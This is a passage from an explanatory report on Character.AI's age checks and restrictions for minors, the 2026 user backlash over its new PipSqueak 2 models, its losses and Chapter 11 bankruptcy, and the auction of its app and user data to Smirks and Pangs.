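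Many adults liked the idea of a service without children, who they thought lowered its quality, but they disliked the idea of proving their own age. One 20-year-old wrote on the forum that there was "no way in hell" they would give a chatbot site their ID, according to Harrison Dupré. Others mentioned recent data leaks at the chat service Discord and the dating-safety app Tea.

Persona's promise to delete documents after a week answers part of this objection, but it doesn't cover the behavioural data Character.AI collects for its own age estimate. *AI Chatbots' Coming Age-Verification Headache*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that Character.AI's terms let it share users' data with "vendors, affiliates, advertising partners" without naming them. People also tell characters things they would not put on a dating profile, so a leak that connected chats to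 real names could be very embarrassing.

Other adults were willing to prove their age but couldn't. In mid-November, Cubbins (2025) reported in PiunikaWeb that adults had been warned they would lose chat within a week, even though the option to verify was missing from their settings. One was an 18-year-old paying subscriber. A moderator referred users to a help page, which said the feature was being rolled out gradually and people without it didn't need to do anything yet.

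The company may not have misclassified all of these people. Some users realized that the notice could be a general reminder sent to many accounts, and Cubbins suggested that users test this by chatting for two hours to see whether the app stopped them. Nobody outside the company seems to know how many adults the system flagged.

### Advocates who feared a sudden end

Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the families, called the announcement a "good first step". She complained to Fortune that the company had not explained how it would check ages, protect privacy, or address the effect on young people emotionally dependent on the characters. She told Bloomberg Law that the age limit should have been there from the start (*Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues*).

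Jodi Halpern, a bioethicist at the University of California, Berkeley, supported the ban but worried that in the weeks after it some teenagers might feel as if their "best friend just died", she said in KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids*. She asked California's health department to warn parents, and the department did not answer KQED's questions about whether it would. Her fear had a precedent in Setzer, who became despondent after his mother took away his phone. His mother later understood his state as a mixture of withdrawal and grief.

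A spokesperson said the company had consulted experts in teenagers' online safety, announced the change widely and given teenagers lists of mental health resources. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media thought this was too little. He wanted a slower reduction, direct referrals to clinicians for teenagers in distress, and advice for parents on recognising dependence.

Four weeks was better than the overnight change at Replika, which upset many users. But Torney's proposal also has a drawback, because children would rely on a filter with known gaps during each extra week of weaning. No study seems to have measured how Character.AI's teenagers fared after 25 November, so it is unclear whether the company chose a good pace.

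### Did the exclusion remove the case for filtering adults?

The best objection to letting adults turn off the filter on sexual content had been that the company couldn't tell who was an adult. Once it barred minors from open-ended chat and began checking ages, users could reasonably ask why the filter should stay.

Their case did get stronger, but Character.AI's age check is a poor basis for a toggle because it treats people as adults unless something suggests otherwise. A 15-year-old whom the check misses gets ordinary filtered chat, but would get explicit chat if there were a toggle. The company could avoid most of this by letting only people who had passed Persona's check switch the filter off. Adults who refuse to show a selfie or an ID would then keep the filter, which seems fair because they can do without the feature.

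Jain objects instead that adults are also susceptible to the manipulation she sees in the design of these products. That is a reason to worry about characters that encourage dependence or self-harm, whatever the user's age, but a much weaker reason to stop a 30-year-old from writing a sex scene. A toggle for sexual content would leave in place the checks on replies about starvation and self-harm, which were the worst in Kentucky's complaint.

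Character.AI does not seem to have announced any loosening of its rules for verified adults after November 2025, and its 2026 terms still allowed it to block messages. Adults who handed over an ID therefore regained only the chat they had before.

OpenAI, which has far more money than Character.AI, said in October 2025 that it would let verified adults generate erotica with ChatGPT later that year. It then postponed the feature several times and still had no launch date by September 2026, according to the Brazilian newspaper Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

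In August 2026, OpenAI also began moving every under-18 it could detect to a restricted version of ChatGPT that avoids romantic language and doesn't imply that it has feelings (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT for Teens*). In October, Common Sense Media found that some of the promised guardrails did not work (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*). Character.AI had tried something similar with its teen model before it ended open-ended chat for minors. Without those chats, the company no longer has to control every reply to teenagers it has identified, but it still has to identify them.

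## Why did users revolt in 2026, and did the restrictions sink the company?

By the spring of 2026, Character.AI's users had half a dozen grievances. According to 404 Media's *‘Lobotomized’*, published in May, the company had replaced several well-liked chat models with a set called PipSqueak 2. It had also tightened the limits on free use, put advertisements throughout the app, promoted a feature that animates characters as video, added content restrictions and introduced age checks. "They finally shot themselves in the foot. RIP C.AI," read one of the top posts on the main Reddit forum. The company filed for bankruptcy in October, but the restrictions are unlikely to have been the main reason, because it had been losing money so fast.

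### An angry spring

Employees had asked for feedback on PipSqueak 2 in a forum thread and got about 1,000 comments, almost all negative. The top commenter hated the model and found it "way over dramatic". Another user told 404 Media that it felt generic and "lobotomized", the word a Replika user had used three years earlier. The user also said that it narrated a lot of action but rarely took part in dialogue.

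Some users set up breakaway forums, such as CharacterAIRevolution and CharacteraiResistance, to fight the changes or look for other apps. Others seemed to be drifting away. "I'm no longer addicted, I guess," one wrote. 404 Media's reporter had never seen a user base so uniformly upset.

Company staff help moderate the main forum and could have removed hostile posts, yet hundreds stayed up. A few loud people are therefore unlikely to have produced the whole revolt. Like the 2023 petitions, though, the posts don't show what most users thought.

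The company also made these changes over about a year. It launched advertising in mid-2025, began checking ages that November and added in-app purchases in early 2026. The stricter limits on free use were only weeks old when 404 Media wrote about them. Many people were probably angry about the accumulated changes rather than one bad update.

### Safety rules or cost-cutting?

Character.AI introduced the new content restrictions and age checks in response to lawsuits and regulators. By May, Pennsylvania was suing too, because characters had claimed to be licensed medical professionals. The advertisements and limits on free use were meant to earn or save money. A limit might incidentally help someone who chats for 13 hours a day, but it is a weak safeguard if users can pay to get around it.

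It is harder to tell whether restrictions explain the complaints about PipSqueak 2. Users said its characters were melodramatic and narrated instead of talking. The company could have trained it to be more cautious, as it did with the teen model, but that would have made the characters timid, and the filter would not make them narrate. The complaints fit a switch to a different model, which the company had financial reasons to make.

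Character.AI used to build models from scratch, which is very expensive. It began moving away from this after Google rehired its two founders in 2024 in a $2.7 billion deal, according to Futurism. By the summer of 2025 it was relying on open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt, from DeepSeek and Meta, according to PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs*. The chief executive, Colin Adams, later told the bankruptcy court that the company had reduced its losses by "post-training open-weight models rather than developing proprietary foundation models". Post-training means training a finished model further for a particular job, in this case playing characters.

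Offering fewer models probably also saved money, because each model in use needs its own share of the chips. There is no public confirmation that PipSqueak 2 is an adapted open-weight model, or that the company withdrew the older models to save money, but cost is a better guess than safety as the reason for withdrawing them.

The ads, usage limits and melodramatic model that users complained about were mostly the result of Character.AI's shortage of money. Those problems would have remained even if the company had dropped every content restriction that spring.

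### The company's finances

On 12 October 2026, Character.AI filed for Chapter 11, the US bankruptcy procedure that lets a company keep operating while it reorganises or sells itself. In its post *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and warned that it would wind down the platform if it found no suitable buyer.

Adams gave the numbers in a declaration to the court. Koebler's *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (2026) reported on it for 404 Media, and Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) gives the fullest summary of his figures. The table's monthly averages for 2026 are the eight-month totals, $56.1 million for computing and $19.7 million for pay, divided by eight.

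| | Period | $ million a month |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | 2024 | 13.8 |
| Computing | 2025 | 10.0 |
| Computing | January to August 2026 | 7.0 |
| Salaries and benefits | January to August 2026 | 2.5 |
| Subscription revenue | Best month | 2.8 |
| Revenue from all sources | Best month | 5.3 |
| Overall loss | As of August 2026 | 8 to 9 |

Several outlets have repeated these figures, but they all rely on Koebler's reading of the declaration. PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026) also misstates one of them, reporting that monthly revenue "exceeded" $5.3 million when that was the total for the best month.

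PYMNTS provides some independent support for a best month of $2.8 million. In the summer of 2025, it put the company's revenue at about $30 million a year, or $2.5 million a month, most of it from subscriptions. Bot Mutiny also read a separate court application in which the company blamed its cash shortage on high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement".

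If the figures are right, computing alone cost $4.7 million a month more in 2025 than the company earned from all sources in its best month. In 2026, computing and pay together came to about $9.5 million a month, so even if revenue had matched the record every month, the company would have lost $4.2 million a month before legal costs. Koebler reports that the company told the court that legal costs contributed to the bankruptcy but that the business was unsustainable even without them.

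### Could a freer service have paid for itself?

A subscription cost about $10 a month, so peak revenue of $2.8 million a month represents roughly 280,000 subscribers, or 1.4% of the service's 20 million monthly users. The restrictions may have kept revenue low, but to account for the whole monthly gap of $4.2 million, they would have to have driven away or put off another 420,000 subscribers, one and a half times the peak number. Even that assumes the company could have served them at no extra cost.

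The filter probably doesn't explain all of that. If all 20,000 people who had signed the petition for a filter toggle by April 2023 had become subscribers, they would have paid $200,000 a month, about 2% of the company's 2026 computing and payroll costs.

On the other hand, a service with a toggle might have attracted many people who never signed anything. Companion apps earned $150 million on phones in the first quarter of 2026, more than 12 times as much as in the same quarter of 2023, according to PYMNTS. At its record revenue rate, Character.AI would earn about $16 million in three months, including revenue from outside the phone apps. Some of its users may well have taken their money to less restricted rivals, but there don't seem to be figures for how many.

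More users would also have required more computing, though it isn't clear how much. In June 2024 the company said it spent less than one cent per hour of conversation. Kentucky's figure of 2 billion minutes of use a month is about 33 million hours, which would cost around $330,000 at one cent an hour. The actual computing bill in 2025 was $10 million, or 30 cents an hour. The usage and cost figures come from different times, and the company may have counted only the direct cost of producing text. The rest could have gone to training, images and video, idle chips, or more expensive models. If chat itself was cheap, limiting free chat would have annoyed many people while saving little money.

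### What the lawsuits did

Many AI companies lose money for years without going bankrupt. Koebler argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have survived by repeatedly raising money, while Google and Meta can subsidise their AI products with advertising revenue. Character.AI raised $150 million in 2023 at a valuation of $1 billion, but by 2026 it couldn't find anyone to rescue it.

Legal trouble probably did make the company harder to sell. Before filing for bankruptcy, it received one unusable offer from 28 potential buyers, and its banker blamed the lawsuits and regulators (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai drew one unusable offer from 28 potential buyers*). The banker had an interest in that explanation, since the less flattering alternative was that nobody wanted an app with these losses. But the bankruptcy sale gives the banker's account some support. In such a sale, the buyer can take the assets "free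 and clear" of old claims, according to the company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Once that was on offer, at least two bidders wanted the app, though the deadline and publicity of an auction may also have helped.

The company still had $59.4 million in cash when it filed, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Character.ai loses 66 of its 86 staff to Disney*. That was enough for about seven months at August's rate of loss. It seems to have chosen a sale while it could still afford to keep the app running.

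The lawsuits can't be blamed on the restrictions, however, because the families and states were suing over safeguards they considered too weak or too late. If those cases scared investors away, the company might have been better off introducing effective restrictions earlier, even if that had angered more users.

### What the figures leave open

It is unknown how many users the under-18 measure, the filter and the new models each drove away. PYMNTS reported 20 million monthly users in February 2025, nine months before teenagers lost open-ended chat. The Kentucky Attorney General gave "over 20 million" in January 2026, six weeks after they lost it, and a group of states gave the same figure in October, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The states were probably repeating an old figure, since the number is unlikely to have stayed the same.

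*Character.AI ogłasza upadłość. Miliony użytkowników nie wystarczyły, by opłacić rachunki za AI* (2026), an article in the Polish magazine iMagazine, puts the number of users at about 12 million in October 2026 but doesn't name a source. A fall from 20 million to 12 million would be a loss of about 40%, but it could reflect the exclusion of teenagers, dislike of PipSqueak 2, the ads, competition from other apps, or some combination of these.

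Revenue is no clearer, because the published accounts don't date the record month of $5.3 million. Revenue was about $2.5 million a month in the summer of 2025, so the record probably came later, with the help of advertising. If it came in 2026, revenue kept growing after the teenagers left, but if it came in the autumn of 2025, their departure may have ended the growth.

The under-18 measure could have helped the company's finances. Teenagers presumably subscribe less often than adults, but their chats use the same chips. Computing costs fell by 30% between 2025 and 2026, and fewer users may have been one reason, alongside cheaper chips and models. However, the teenagers' departure also left the company with fewer people to show ads to.

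### The sale

Disney, which in 2025 had demanded that Character.AI stop using Disney characters, offered $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of the company's technology. Rijo (2026) reported in *Disney budgets $180m for Character.ai staff, $20m for the bankrupt company* that Disney also budgeted $180 million for the staff but did not want the app, the chats, the user data or the finished models. By the time of the bankruptcy filing, 66 of the 86 employees had gone to Disney and 18 were left to run the service.

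The rest attracted an opening bid of $10 million from Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC. The firm was formed in Delaware one day before Character.AI selected it, according to Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai users' chats face a $10m sale to Smirks and Pangs*. Character.AI tried to keep the backer's name secret, but the judge would approve the bid only if the name was disclosed. The backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, as Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*.

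On 2 December the company announced that Smirks and Pangs had won the auction for its app, brand and models with a bid of more than $32 million (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* that $24.7 million of the bid is cash. Disney won its licence for $20 million. Immersive Holdings can buy the app if the sale to Smirks and Pangs fails.

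Neither sale is final. The court has set a hearing for 7 and 8 December, and the company hopes to complete both sales around the end of the month.

### Safeguards that a buyer could reverse

State attorneys general have warned that Character.AI's limits on minors are voluntary, so a new owner could reverse them. The company itself had argued in January, in its reply to Kentucky's lawsuit, that the limits were voluntary. Unless a law, court order or contract requires a safeguard, any owner can drop it.

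In October, 39 states and the District of Columbia set nine conditions for anyone who acquired the platform and its users' data. The company's template sale contract contained none of them (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*). The contract that Smirks and Pangs signed on 16 November covered minors and age checks, but only through the seller's promises to the buyer, which expire when the sale closes. The buyer committed to no privacy or safety rules after that date (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*). The contract also depended on a court order that would impose no duties on the buyer without its agreement. That month, 42 attorneys general moved to block the sale.

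In its one concession over the auction, the company now promises not to transfer under-18 accounts or their data to Smirks and Pangs. This should protect the chats of most teenagers who gave their real age. It can't protect those whom the company still takes for adults, because their accounts will move with everyone else's. Some of the protected teenagers may also lose access to their old conversations, which they could still read after November 2025, unless they export them first.

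The exclusion also covers only existing accounts, so it would not in itself stop a new owner from letting teenagers sign up again.

The buyer, Smirks and Pangs, has said little about its plans. According to the company's announcement, it intends to keep up Character.AI's "high safety and privacy standards". The attorneys general would dispute that Character.AI had such standards, and a commitment in a blog post is much weaker than a condition in a court order. The announcement doesn't mention the filter, a toggle for adults, the advertisements or the return of the older models.

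The new owner will be under pressure to make changes. If the app loses $8 million to $9 million a month, its losses would equal its cash price in about three months. The departures to Disney should reduce the wage bill by perhaps $2 million a month, which still leaves a large gap. Obvious ways to narrow it include showing more ads, tightening limits on free users, loosening the rules for paying adults, or readmitting teenagers, which the states fear.

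No news report seems to have gathered users' reactions to the bankruptcy, so it is hard to say whether those who revolted in the spring were pleased or frightened, or had already left. In October, the company told subscribers that their plans and billing would continue for the time being, and reminded all users that they could download their data or delete their accounts.
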